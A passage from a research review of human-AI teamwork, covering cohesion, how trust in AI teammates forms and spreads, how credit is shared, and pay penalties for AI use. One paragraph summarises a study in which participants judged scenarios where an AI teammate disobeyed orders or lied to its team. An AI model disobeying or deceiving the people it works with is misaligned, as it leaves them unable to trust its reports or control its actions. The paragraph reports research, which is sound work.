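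The study also cannot show whether the loss of belonging in the rescue study would fade. In their reflections, students used words like "we" more over time with both versions of the agent, but people who meet every week usually get to know each other anyway. Researchers would have to follow all-human teams over the same weeks to find out.

### United against the machine

People may become closer when they work with a machine they dislike. In the second of two experiments in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), 20 teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes on a difficult puzzle by video call. The researchers introduced a voice called the Puzzle Master as an AI assistant, but its messages were recorded and played at fixed times. The voice sounded either human or robotic, and its hints were either helpful or useless.

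Judging by the pronouns they used, teams with the useless robotic voice were the most cohesive. Teams with a useless voice that sounded human rarely said "we". Riedl and colleagues suggest that people could easily treat the robotic voice as an outsider and unite against it, while the human-sounding voice was harder to exclude. This is consistent with the finding that students bonded despite their annoying cheerleader. However, with only five teams per condition, a few talkative teams could have produced the pattern.

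### Borrowed words

The Puzzle Master also affected teams' vocabulary. The puzzle used unfamiliar symbols, so teams had to invent names for things. After the voice used a name for a main part of the puzzle, the team's use of that name rose by about six percentage points, compared with names the voice had not just used. The rise was 15 points when the voice was helpful and sounded human. Teams also talked more about whatever the voice had just mentioned.

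This happened even though 77 per cent of people, when asked, said the voice was not part of the team. However, the Puzzle Master was only a set of recordings, and people may have thought it knew the correct names. A language-model agent that argues with the team might have more or less influence.

In the other experiment, Riedl and colleagues tested whether people keep using an AI's words after their conversation with it ends. They had 97 people use ChatGPT, as a tool rather than a team member, to answer five customer complaints. ChatGPT wrote warmly for half of the people, with words such as "sorry", and formally for the rest, with words such as "regarding". Afterwards, each person discussed the work for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which style that person had seen.

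People naturally repeat words that belong to the task, such as "response". To allow for this, the researchers compared each person's speech with the words ChatGPT had shown them and with the words it had shown someone in the other condition. On average, an utterance shared 3.00 words with the first set and 2.79 with the second (p = 0.0185).

The difference of 0.21 is about one extra word in every five utterances. The paper describes the effect as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. The evidence that people carry an AI's style into their next conversation is reasonably good, but the effect is small.

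Riedl and colleagues think that written instructions would probably have a similar influence. In practice, though, a company can check an instruction sheet before handing it out, but it cannot check every sentence an AI will write. If many teams use the same model, they may also pick up the same words from it.

### A robot that admits its mistakes

The clearest evidence that an artificial member can bring people together comes from a 2020 experiment by Traeger and colleagues, in which 51 groups of three people and a robot each played 30 rounds of a collaborative game. At the end of each round, the robot in some groups made a vulnerable statement, such as admitting a mistake. In other groups, it made a neutral statement or stayed silent.

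People in groups with the vulnerable robot talked substantially more with each other than people in the other groups. They also shared the conversation somewhat more equally and viewed their group more positively. A plausible explanation is that the robot's admissions made it easier for people to talk about their own mistakes.

This experiment avoids two problems with the chat studies. Every group had three people and a robot, so the number of human partners cannot explain the difference. The researchers also measured how much the people talked to each other rather than how they felt about the team. People talked to each other more with a vulnerable robot than with a neutral or silent one, but no group played without a robot, so the experiment did not test whether a vulnerable robot is better than none.

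### Manner, share of the talk and the empty seat

In experiments, the direction of the effect seems to depend partly on the agent's manner. The supportive and contrarian agents in Yan and colleagues' study followed the same schedule and wrote messages of similar length, but had opposite effects on the discussion. The vulnerable and neutral robots both spoke at the end of each round, but people talked more after the vulnerable statements.

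How much the agent talks probably matters too. The robot spoke at the end of each round, so it could not interrupt a conversation, whereas the agents in the rescue and survival tasks competed with people for attention throughout. However, the evidence is only correlational, because none of these studies varied how much an agent wrote while keeping its manner the same.

People sometimes welcome more talk from an agent. Students rated Alex Ivy as more helpful in sessions where it wrote more, although the software limited it to a minority of the turns. An agent can help with the task and still leave people feeling less valued, so researchers need to measure both effects.

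In the rescue and survival tasks, the agent also replaced a person, which removes some human conversation whatever the agent's manner. An experiment could keep three people in every group, vary the agent's manner separately from how much it writes, and count only what the people say to each other.

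## When do people trust an AI member, and does that trust spread in the group?

People trust an AI member less after it makes mistakes, and their trust often recovers only partly when the AI improves. They also take their view of the AI from human teammates they trust. The few experiments on the subject suggest that distrust spreads more easily than trust. However, researchers use "trust" to mean at least three different things, and a group can have a lot of one and little of another.

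### Three things called trust

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* defines trust in an agent as being willing to make oneself vulnerable and act on the agent's decisions, expecting it to help reach a common goal. The simplest way to measure this is with a questionnaire, in which people rate statements such as "I consider it a reliable partner". People risk nothing by giving a high rating, so it may not predict what they do when they have something to lose.

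Other researchers measure trust by whether people give something up, such as money or control of a decision. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) recorded whether 31 people accepted or rejected an artificial teammate's recommendations in an air-traffic game. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) asked 89 people to estimate a quantity, showed them a machine's recommendation and let them revise their answer. Someone who first says 40, sees the machine's 60 and settles on 50 has moved halfway to the machine's answer, which gives a trust score of 0.5. In both studies, each person worked alone with one machine.

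The third meaning of trust is calibrated reliance, or relying on the agent when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. Ratings and costly acts can't show this on their own, because neither measures the agent's accuracy.

### High trust, poor calibration

Suppose a person and an AI member check 100 photographs of a bridge for cracks. These numbers are invented:

| Photographs | Number | AI is right | Person alone is right |
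|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70 | 68 | 56 |
| Blurred | 30 | 12 | 21 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 77 |

A person who always follows the AI gets 80 photographs right, and may well give it top marks in a questionnaire. The same person would get 89 right (68 clear and 21 blurred) by following the AI only on the clear photographs and deciding alone on the blurred ones. Their trust is badly calibrated because they rely on the AI as heavily on the blurred photographs, where it is right 40 per cent of the time, as on the clear ones, where it is right 97 per cent of the time.

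It helps to know which cases an 80-per-cent-accurate agent tends to get wrong. Following the agent in a random 80 per cent of cases would give only about 79 correct answers in 100. A person who couldn't tell which cases were hard for the agent would do best to follow it every time, since it is slightly more accurate than they are overall.

*Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* summarises experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people tended to trust an automated aid they had never used, even when their own judgement was better. After some experience, they used it too little, even when it outperformed them. Continuous feedback on the aid's performance compared with the person's removed this underuse. Feedback was also associated with better results in the studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined.

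### After an error

In an advice-taking study described by Kargarnovin and colleagues, trust fell quickly when the AI became less accurate and only partly recovered when its accuracy returned. This looks like poor calibration, though some caution is reasonable because people who don't know why an agent failed can't be sure the fault is gone.

Trust also declined over time in drone crews studied by McNeese, Demir and colleagues, in which a hidden person played the AI member. The crews that performed worst trusted the AI member least. Poor results may have lowered their trust, or low trust may have made them work less well with it.

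Mistakes seem to matter less when they have minor consequences. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe a game in which people and an AI often misunderstood each other, yet the players stayed calm and said both sides had made mistakes.

An AI can lose trust by acting unethically as well as by performing poorly. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, an AI teammate's unethical actions affected nearly every measure of trust, but trust in it returned to its first-mission level by the third mission. In another experiment in the review by Kargarnovin and colleagues, trust in an unethical AI stayed low as people gained experience with it, while trust in the human partner held steady or rose. It is unclear why trust in the AI recovered in only one of these experiments.

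### When a message is unclear

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence*, studied misunderstandings in pairs. They gave 126 people about 18 minutes to plan and write an astronomy column with a partner, who was either a trained assistant posing as another participant or an AI based on the language model DeepSeek.

Each partner followed a script that caused two misunderstandings. In one, it left out something important, for example by answering only part of a proposal. In the other, it said something vague, such as "You should know what I mean". Every participant experienced both, in random order, so the experiment crossed two types of team with two types of misunderstanding.

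Trust hardly differed between the two types of team (0.12 standard deviations, p = 0.38), but with about 63 people in each type, the data are also consistent with a difference of almost half a standard deviation. The researchers also report that vague messages lowered trust more than omissions did (p = 0.047), and that this difference was larger with an AI partner (p = 0.044).

The second result is hard to accept, because participants rated their trust only once, after they had experienced both misunderstandings. A single rating can't show which one reduced trust. The paper is also inconsistent about the cause, which is omissions by the AI in the abstract but vague messages in the results and conclusion. The experiment had no condition without misunderstandings, so it can't show how much they reduced trust in total.

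Chen and Zhang suggest that omissions do less harm because people notice them and ask about them. This is plausible. A better test would give each person only one kind of misunderstanding, or measure trust after each kind.

### Explanations and apologies

Explanations can help an AI regain trust, depending on what the AI did. Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues had people judge scenarios in which an AI teammate explained its actions. The explanations raised trust when the AI had disobeyed orders and lowered it when the AI had lied. An explanation may reveal a good reason for disobeying, but explaining a lie mostly confirms that it was deliberate. The participants only read about the AI, so people harmed by its decision might react differently.

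In a study that Kargarnovin and colleagues review, transparency helped repair trust after a failure, but a very human-like AI that admitted its mistakes seemed less competent than a less human-like version. People may expect more of a human-like agent, so its failures disappoint them more.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that people talked more with each other around a robot that admitted mistakes. That experiment measured conversation, and the robot may have made people more comfortable without making them think it was good at the game.

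An apology also doesn't improve calibration unless it includes information about when the agent is likely to fail again. Gonzalez and colleagues recommend that an AI state its confidence and its reasons for doubt, so that people know when to check its work. In the bridge example, a warning on each blurred photograph would produce up to nine more correct answers.

### How trust passes between people

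In a group, people can form an opinion of an AI they have barely used. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) argues that trust depends partly on reputation, including gossip, which models of one person and one machine leave out.

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. A person's expected trust in a robot depends on their accumulated good experiences (α) and bad experiences (β):

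expected trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Working with the robot adds to α when it succeeds and to β when it fails. Hearing a teammate's opinion also counts. If the teammate trusts the robot more than the person does, α grows by

weight of good news × trust in the teammate × difference between their ratings

If the teammate trusts it less, β grows in the same way, using a separate weight for bad news.

For example, someone with α = 5 and β = 5 has a trust of 0.5 in the robot. They trust their teammate at 0.8, and the weights for good and bad news are both 5. If the teammate reports a trust of 0.8, α grows by 5 × 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 1.2, and trust rises to 6.2 ÷ 11.2, or 0.55. If the teammate reports 0.2, β grows by 1.2 instead, and trust falls to 5 ÷ 11.2, or 0.45. With a weight of 10 for bad news, trust would fall to 0.40, so distrust would spread more easily than trust. If the person did not trust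 the teammate at all, neither report would have any effect.

The researchers tested the model with 15 pairs of people and two drones that helped them spot threats. One drone was 90 per cent accurate and the other 60 per cent. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, rated it, and told the other person the rating. They then rated the drone the other person had used. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions differed from people's ratings by an average of 0.044 for the better drone and 0.069 for the worse one. For a version without the teammate's opinions, the differences were 0.075 and 0.095.

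This is weaker evidence that trust spreads than it seems. The full model has six adjustable numbers for each person and drone, while the simpler one has four, and Guo and colleagues measured the errors on the same 16 ratings they had used to fit the models. The simpler model also cannot predict any change after a session in which the person used the other drone. The full model would therefore probably fit somewhat better even if people ignored their teammates.

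### Do people copy trust, or see the same thing?

Two people who watch the same AI fail may both trust it less without influencing each other, so similar levels of trust don't show that trust has spread. *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) partly addresses this problem with an online experiment about perceptions and a second study of behaviour with a physical AI. In both, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted a person's own, but the link disappeared when people considered the teammate less trustworthy.

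If both people were only reacting to the same AI, a person's opinion of the teammate should not matter. But the second study was observational, so people there may have come to doubt a teammate's judgement because they disagreed about the AI, rather than the reverse.

Researchers can test whether trust spreads by controlling what a teammate says about the AI. In *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025), 42 people played a resource game with an AI and a trained actor, who expressed high, neutral or low trust in the AI. Lower trust went with more word copying, which the study treats as a response to uncertainty.

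The clearest evidence that distrust of an AI spreads more easily than trust comes from Duan and colleagues, who linked two drone crews of two people and one AI each. They found this both within a crew and between crews. Within a crew, people formed their opinion of the AI by working with it, while between crews they relied more on what others told them, and expressions of distrust were especially influential. People also favoured their own crew when judging the person who spread the opinion.

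The experiment had 40 participants. If they filled all four human places each time, there were only ten independent sets of linked crews, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Distrust may spread more easily because a warning about a dangerous agent is often more useful than praise for a reliable one. But if the warning is wrong, people who stop using the agent because of it won't find out, and the group could misjudge the agent for a long time. By contrast, the pairs with two drones exchanged ratings based on recent experience, which could help each person judge a drone they had seldom used.

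### Pairs, threes and minorities

A third person may also reduce the disadvantage of being an AI. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, formed 247 two-person teams to design a fitness app. One member was the designer and the other the software developer, and each had facts the other needed. In some teams, the developer played an AI. The researchers trained all the developers to write as people expect software to, such as by sticking to the facts and avoiding emotions. This kept their behaviour similar, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of the AI label.

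PsyPost's *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds* reports that interpersonal trust and perceived trustworthiness were higher in all-human pairs, although performance was the same. The article attributes the ratings to the developers, probably by mistake, since a developer's partner was always presented as human. In a second study, 318 people worked in groups of three, with a marketing expert added, and trust did not differ.

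Perhaps people in threes can lean on the other person, so the AI matters less to how they feel about the team. Similarly, there was no machine penalty when one supposed AI joined three people in a public goods game. However, 318 people make at most 106 teams of three, so the second study had fewer than half as many teams as the first, and it recruited partly from a different university. People were not randomly assigned to pairs or threes, so team size may not be the cause.

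Gonzalez and colleagues state that trust and shared knowledge can be lower in teams where people are the minority. They cite Georganta and Ulfert, but neither of those studies had such a team. The pairs had one person and one supposed AI, and the teams of three had two people. The claim may well be true, because someone with two AI teammates has no other person to consult. Testing it would require comparing teams of the same size with one, two and three people.

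Kargarnovin and colleagues report that trust and distrust carry over from one AI to another more readily than from one human to another. In a group with several AI members, one poor agent could therefore reduce a good one's influence. People are much more likely to accept a recommendation when an AI and a human teammate both make it, and they often side with the human when the two disagree.

### Agreement about the rules

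Trust also depends on what people think their group approves of. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of this with 7,917 people in total.

The main game had four roles. A Helper received money and either split it equally with a Beneficiary, who had none, or kept it all. A Punisher could give up a quarter of their own money to take half from a Helper who had kept everything. A Trustor then learned what the Helper or the Punisher had done and decided how much money to send that player. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the recipient chose how much to return.

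The researchers measured trust as the share of their money that Trustors sent. The gain from sharing is the share sent to Helpers who shared minus the share sent to those who did not:

| Who could share, and with whom | Trust gained by sharing |
|---|---|
| A person, with a person | 54 points |
| A bot, with a person | 45 points |
| A person, with a bot | 36 points |

A bot therefore gained less trust than a person for the same generous act. People also gained less trust by being generous to a bot than to a person, mainly because Trustors penalised selfishness towards bots less. Trustors sent 27 per cent of their money to people who had shared nothing with a bot, but 14 per cent to those who had shared nothing with a person. Helpers who shared received similar amounts, 63 per cent for sharing with a bot and 68 per cent for sharing with a person.

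Punishing had a similar effect on trust. Defending a person by punishing a selfish Helper earned the Punisher 21 points of trust, while defending a bot earned only 5. But people who punished a selfish bot gained about as much trust as those who punished a selfish person (19 and 21 points). These figures do not support the claim in the paper's discussion that punishing bots earned less trust.

In the third study, participants estimated how many others thought that Helpers should share. The trust gained by sharing was about 2.6 points higher for each additional 10 percentage points of perceived agreement. This is a correlation, and the trust decisions were imagined, although the researchers paid participants for accurate estimates. Participants tended to underestimate the level of agreement.

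Makovi and colleagues then tried to correct that belief, with mixed results. In the fourth study, they invited Trustors back about a year later and told them that 93 per cent of people in a similar study thought Helpers should share. The trust that bots gained by sharing rose from 44 to 55 points, but the trust that people gained by sharing with bots did not clearly change. The fifth study randomly assigned Trustors to see a similar message or none. The gain rose from 37 to 46 points for people who shared with bots, but did not clearly rise for bots that shared.

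The fourth study had no group that came back without receiving the message, so its result may reflect something else that changed during the year. The fifth analysed only the 78 per cent of recipients who believed the message, while the published group sizes indicate that the comparison group lost nobody this way. People who believe what researchers tell them may be more trusting or attentive in general, so the two groups were no longer fully comparable. Most of the evidence fits the idea that perceived agreement builds trust, but the experiments do not yet establish it.

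### When ratings and behaviour disagree

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people worked with artificial agents at four levels of autonomy. Their trust ratings did not clearly differ between levels (p = 0.262), but the number of photographs they took by hand did (p = 0.039). The researchers treated taking photographs by hand as a sign of distrust, and people did it most when the agents only gave advice. The evidence is borderline, since a test of both measures together gave p = 0.06. An agent that only advises may also leave more work for people, who would then take more photographs whether or not they trusted it.

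People can also follow an AI without trusting it. Kargarnovin and colleagues report that people under time pressure may rely on an AI's suggestions even while they judge it less useful. *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (2024), which covers the puzzle experiment with the recorded voice, found that teams adopted the AI's words even when they did not trust it. Researchers therefore cannot conclude that an AI has little influence just because people report distrusting it in a questionnaire.

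Which measure should count depends on what the researcher wants to know:

| Question | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| Do people want to keep working with the AI? | Ratings, and a real choice of teammate |
| Will they take a risk on it? | Money or decisions they hand over |
| Do they use it well? | How often they follow it when it is right, and when it is wrong |
| Does it shape their thinking? | Changes in their words and choices, whatever they say about trust |

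The third question matters most for safety, and a single rate of reliance is not enough to answer it. In the bridge example, the person who follows the AI every time accepts all 80 of its correct answers and all 20 of its wrong ones. The person who follows it only on clear photographs relies on it for 68 of the correct answers and two of the wrong ones.

Researchers could usefully run the same test on apologies and endorsements, using an accurate agent and an inaccurate one, like the two drones. If an apology raises reliance on both equally, it has increased people's trust without helping them tell which agent deserves it.

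## Who gets the credit when a mixed team succeeds?

In experiments, people usually give an AI less credit than a person for the same contribution, and pay workers less for using AI. But most of these studies involve imagined teams or one person with a chatbot. There is little direct evidence about how members of a real mixed group share the credit.

A member's actual contribution is the difference they made to the result, and their perceived contribution is the difference others think they made. Their reward is what they receive in return, such as money, a promotion or their name on the work. These do not always match. In the collective-risk game, for example, most people in the failed mixed groups underestimated how much the agents had paid.

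### Measuring what each member added

Suppose two people, A and B, and an AI, M, work together and score 90 points. Researchers have also measured every smaller combination:

| Who works | A | B | M | A and B | A and M | B and M | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 90 |

Crediting each member with the score they get alone accounts for 70 of the team's 90 points and leaves 20 unassigned. Crediting each member with the points the team would lose without them gives A 40, B 30 and M 40, which adds up to 110, more than the team scored.

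The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoids both problems. It is the average amount a member adds over all the orders in which the team could have formed:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | M adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, M | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| A, M, B | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B, A, M | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| B, M, A | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| M, A, B | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| M, B, A | 40 | 20 | 30 |
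| Average | 30 | 25 | 35 |

The shares always add up to the team's score. A and B are equally good alone, but A's share is larger because A works better with the AI.

Few experiments provide the numbers for this calculation, which requires seven measurements for a team of three and 31 for a team of five. Even the Procter & Gamble experiment did not test the AI alone.

The Shapley value also ignores how hard anyone tried and whether they meant to help. B might have worked all night for those 25 points, while A might have earned 30 by luck.

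### Credit for trying

People care a lot about effort when they judge other people. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues describe a fictional game show in which two contestants lift a box together. Each contestant has a strength from 1 to 10 and uses some percentage of it, so the force they exert is their strength multiplied by that percentage.

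For example, Ana has a strength of 10 and uses 30 per cent of it, while Ben has a strength of 4 and uses 75 per cent. Each exerts a force of 3, and together they just lift a box weighing 6. Neither could have lifted it alone with that force, so each gets half the credit under the Shapley value. In cases like this, people gave more credit to the contestant who was weaker but tried harder. When two contestants tried equally hard, people gave them similar credit even if the stronger one did more of the lifting.

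When judging credit, people also considered what would have happened if the contestants had tried less. Their decisions about bonuses fitted a simpler rule and mostly followed effort. Three older language models, including GPT-4, based credit on force instead, so staff might find their bonuses unfair if a company let such a model share them out.

All the contestants were imaginary people, and it is unclear what effort would mean for an AI. Software that writes a page in two seconds may seem to have made no effort. If people apply the same rule to an AI member, they will probably give it less than its Shapley share.

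### Half the writing, but not half the credit

He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing a text at work with a partner, who was an AI for 77 of them and a colleague for 78. The employees rated who should get authorship credit for different contributions, on a scale from −3 (the participant is the sole author) through 0 (equal authors) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

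| What the partner did | AI partner | Human partner | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 | < 0.001 |
| Elaborated on ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 | < 0.001 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 | 0.09 |
| Wrote half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 | < 0.001 |
| Turned notes into a coherent text | −0.04 | 0.17 | Not significant |
| Wrote the whole text on request | 2.05 | 2.70 | < 0.001 |
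| Wrote the whole text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 | Not significant |

On average, participants considered a colleague who wrote half the text an equal author, but an AI that did the same a secondary author.

The pattern has exceptions, although the paper calls it consistent. The AI received significantly less credit for 11 of the 17 contributions compared. Its average was higher for the two contributions that the partner made without being asked, but neither difference was significant.

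Participants gave an AI more credit for writing a complete text on its own initiative than for doing so on request (p = 0.002). Some explained that the person who asks for the work deserves part of the credit. In a mixed group, an AI member such as Alex Ivy, which posts without a prompt, might therefore receive more credit than a chatbot that waits for questions.

Participants also thought that the amount of work mattered more for a human partner than for an AI. Some mentioned the effort a colleague had put in, but nobody mentioned the AI's effort. This fits the box-lifting results. But this was a vignette study, and almost a third of the participants developed, designed or studied generative AI as part of their job. People who don't work on generative AI and have just finished a real project with one might judge differently.

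### Where does the missing credit go?

The scale in the authorship survey divided credit only between the participant and their partner, so any credit the AI lost went to the participant. When the partner wrote half the text, replacing the colleague with an AI moved the average 0.51 points towards the participant. Participants couldn't give credit to the company that built the AI or the people whose writing had trained it, although some raised the question of training data in their comments. They also couldn't say that part of the credit belonged to nobody.

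A team can divide credit in more ways. In the Shapley example, suppose M gets only 20 of its 35 points. The other 15 could go to the person who worked most closely with the AI, to both people equally, or to the manager who bought the software. If A takes all 15, A ends up with 45 points and B with 25, although their actual contributions differ by only 5.

Some of the credit may go to no one. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), people felt less connected to creative work when they had made it with AI, and rated it as less creative, rather than claiming the AI's contribution as their own.

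Human teammates could lose credit too. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024), people did a creative task with an AI or a supposedly human partner, then rated somebody else's work. Those who had worked with an AI gave lower ratings. The person they rated had not been their partner, so it is uncertain whether people would also be harsher on a colleague who had worked with them and the AI.

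### Lower pay for people who use AI

People who accept help from an AI may feel they keep more of the credit, but others often think they deserve less. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies with 4,956 people, in which participants consistently paid workers less when the workers had used AI. This happened with imaginary workers and with real payments to gig workers, who do short paid jobs online.

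An earlier version with 11 studies, *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025), attributes the lower pay to people's belief that workers who had used AI deserved less credit than those who had not.

The penalty also appeared when the researchers held the quality of the work constant, so worse work does not explain all of it. In the 2026 version, they attribute the penalty to perceived effort and perceived agency, meaning how far the worker seemed to be the source of the main intellectual or creative contribution.

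In the box-lifting game, people paid less for less effort, so part of the penalty may not be specific to AI. But perceived agency also mattered, so effort does not seem to explain the whole penalty.

Workers recovered most of the pay they lost for using AI when they kept creative control over the main part of the task. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, says in The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* that managers who hear only that someone used AI tend to assume it took over the work. Employment contracts that rule out pay cuts also reduced the penalty, so freelancers may lose more than permanent staff.

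### Seen as lazy

The penalty also affects reputation. In four experiments with 4,439 people, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found that people who use AI at work correctly expect others to think less of them. An earlier summary, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), reports that participants saw employees who got help from AI as lazier, less diligent and less competent than those who got other help or none. In a hiring task with real incentives, people who did not use AI hired AI users less often, which suggests the penalty may shrink as more people use AI.

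In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed the same piece of code, and those who believed its author had used AI rated that person's competence 9 per cent lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

Some people will pay to punish AI users. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, had workers count emojis in five pictures and let some of them look up an AI's answers. Another 491 people then received 40 tokens each, which they could spend to destroy a worker's bonus of 100 tokens. Each token spent destroyed five and earned the spender nothing. On average, they destroyed 36 per cent of the bonus of workers who had used the AI for every picture, which cost them about seven tokens, or seven pence.

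Some people destroy others' money in such games for no obvious reason, so AI use does not account for all of the 36 per cent. People also destroyed more of a worker's money the more often that worker had used the AI, which is better evidence that they were punishing AI use. But each participant judged every level of use from zero to five pictures, and seeing the levels together may have encouraged them to punish heavier use more.

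Denying any use of AI did not fully protect workers from punishment. People punished workers who said they had never used it more than workers whose records proved they hadn't, presumably because they suspected that some of the denials were lies.

Fear of being judged for relying on AI can make people work worse. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. They followed the recommendations less often and performed worse when the evaluator who influenced their chance of a contract extension could see how much they relied on the AI. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), workers who had been through the experiment ranked other workers, and they also ranked people lower for relying on AI. They earned money for predicting who would be accurate later, so the rankings reflect beliefs about skill rather than about what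 anyone deserved.

### From one worker to a team

These studies of pay and reputation concern individuals who used AI as a tool. They show that outsiders may value a result less when they know an AI helped, so a manager might also cut the reward of a whole team that includes an AI. They also suggest that people in a group may ignore an AI member's good advice if their colleagues are watching.

Studies in which people judge a stranger who used AI can't show how the members of a mixed group would divide the credit among themselves. A worker who uses a chatbot when others don't may seem to have taken a shortcut, but in a mixed group everyone has the same AI teammate, often because somebody else put it there. Members also see part of the work happen, so they may remember that the AI's first plan failed and a colleague found the mistake, whereas someone who knows only that a stranger used AI has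 to guess who did what.

### Forgetting who had the idea

People's memory of their own work with AI is unreliable. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) had 184 people come up with ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then write one sentence about each idea. They did each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen, and said whether they had used AI for the idea and for the sentence.

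Memory was worst when people had used AI for only one of the two steps. Compared with working entirely alone, people's odds of correctly remembering whether an idea came from working with AI were 95 per cent lower when AI had helped only with the idea, and 86 per cent lower when it had helped only with the sentence.

A 95 per cent drop in the odds of being right means a smaller percentage drop in accuracy. Suppose people are right about 90 per cent of the ideas they developed alone, which is odds of 9 to 1. Cutting those odds by 95 per cent gives 0.45 to 1, or 31 per cent correct, and cutting them by 86 per cent gives 1.26 to 1, or 56 per cent correct.

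People's mistakes did not always favour themselves. They forgot that AI had helped with an idea, but they also credited AI with helping on ideas they had thought of alone if it had later written the sentence. They also overestimated their accuracy, by 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for sentences.

The experiment tested whether people remembered using AI, not whether they knew who had thought of what during a chat. In a group, other members might correct a false memory, but there are also more people's ideas to mix up. A team that divides a bonus months after a project may be relying on poor memories, even if everyone is trying to be fair.

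### Tracing a contribution through a conversation

Software can record who contributed what. Counting words is too crude, because an AI might write a whole text to somebody else's plan, or suggest the plan and write nothing. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) describes a tool that links changes in an image to the person or AI that made them. It cites earlier research in which people did not judge creative contributions by the amount of activity alone.

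Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, traced how people and chatbots shape the goals of their work. Their system, CoTrace, works in four steps:

1. It finds what the conversation is meant to produce, such as a plan for a day in New York, and splits each message into separate actions.
2. It lists the requirements the plan has to meet, such as a rest after lunch, and records who introduced or changed each one.
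3. It looks for indirect influence. If the chatbot's draft contains too much walking and the user then asks for a rest, the draft influenced that requirement.
4. It adds up the influence of each party's actions, and separates shaping the goals from carrying them out.

In 638 real conversations, the chatbots did almost all the work of carrying out the tasks but only 11 to 26 per cent of the work of shaping the goals. Their share was larger for detailed requirements than for overall aims, especially in programming and data analysis. In a separate comparison, models acting as more autonomous agents introduced a smaller share of the requirements than ordinary chatbots did (5 per cent compared with 33 per cent in writing tasks). An AI member that acts without waiting for instructions may therefore have little say in the group's goals.

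The researchers also showed ten people an analysis of their own conversations, which shifted their ratings of the contributions by nearly two points on a five-point scale. The participants may have learned something true or just deferred to the software. CoTrace uses a language model to make its judgements, although the model agreed with human checks more than 90 per cent of the time.

A record of the work cannot settle how much credit anyone deserves. Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that whether AI help should reduce a person's credit depends on the norms of the setting. A detailed record could also backfire, because people who expect to lose credit have a reason to use private tools that leave no trace. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists used AI widely but avoided discussing it with colleagues for fear of seeming lazy.

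### An experiment in which the team divides the credit

None of these experiments had members of a real mixed group work together and then divide credit or a bonus. The closest is the bargaining game, in which players labelled AI received smaller shares, but nobody had worked for the points being divided.

Finding errors in a long document would be a suitable task. Three people and a language-model agent search separately for ten minutes, then compare notes in a chat and hand in one list. Researchers can tell from the separate lists what any combination of members would have found, so they don't need extra sessions to calculate the Shapley value. If each error is worth one point, the members who found it share the point equally. For example, if only one person and the agent found an error, they get half a point each.

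Each person then answers three questions in private:

| What it measures | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Perceived contribution | Estimates how many errors each member found, with a payment for accuracy |
| Credit | Rates every member from 0 to 10, with no fixed total |
| Reward | Divides a real bonus among the other three members, or leaves some of it unspent |

Participants cannot pay themselves, so greed does not distort how they divide the money. Credit has no fixed total, so a low rating for the agent does not automatically raise anyone else's. The researchers would have to say in advance what happens to money given to the agent, for example that it returns to the research budget. The experiment needs separate measures of credit and reward because some people may think the agent did the most work and still see no point in paying it.

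To isolate the label effect, researchers could tell half the groups that the agent is a person, though this would deceive them. If the agent gets less credit under the AI label, credit has shifted to the people if theirs is higher, while total credit has fallen if theirs is unchanged. Researchers could also have one person in some groups give the agent its instructions, to test whether that person gains most. With about 100 groups under each label, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between group averages.

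The researchers could also ask everyone a week later who found which error. The Shapley shares would cover only the separate searches, though. An agent that found nothing might still improve the final list by persuading the others to drop a false alarm, and researchers would have to look for that contribution in the chat.

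## Who gets the blame when a mixed team fails?

When one person and one AI make a mistake together and nobody knows who caused it, people hold the person more responsible than they would if both were human. People shift blame towards the AI when they learn that it chose the harmful action or did most of the work. Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignette studies, and most of the imagined teams have only two members.

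### Cause, blame and answerability

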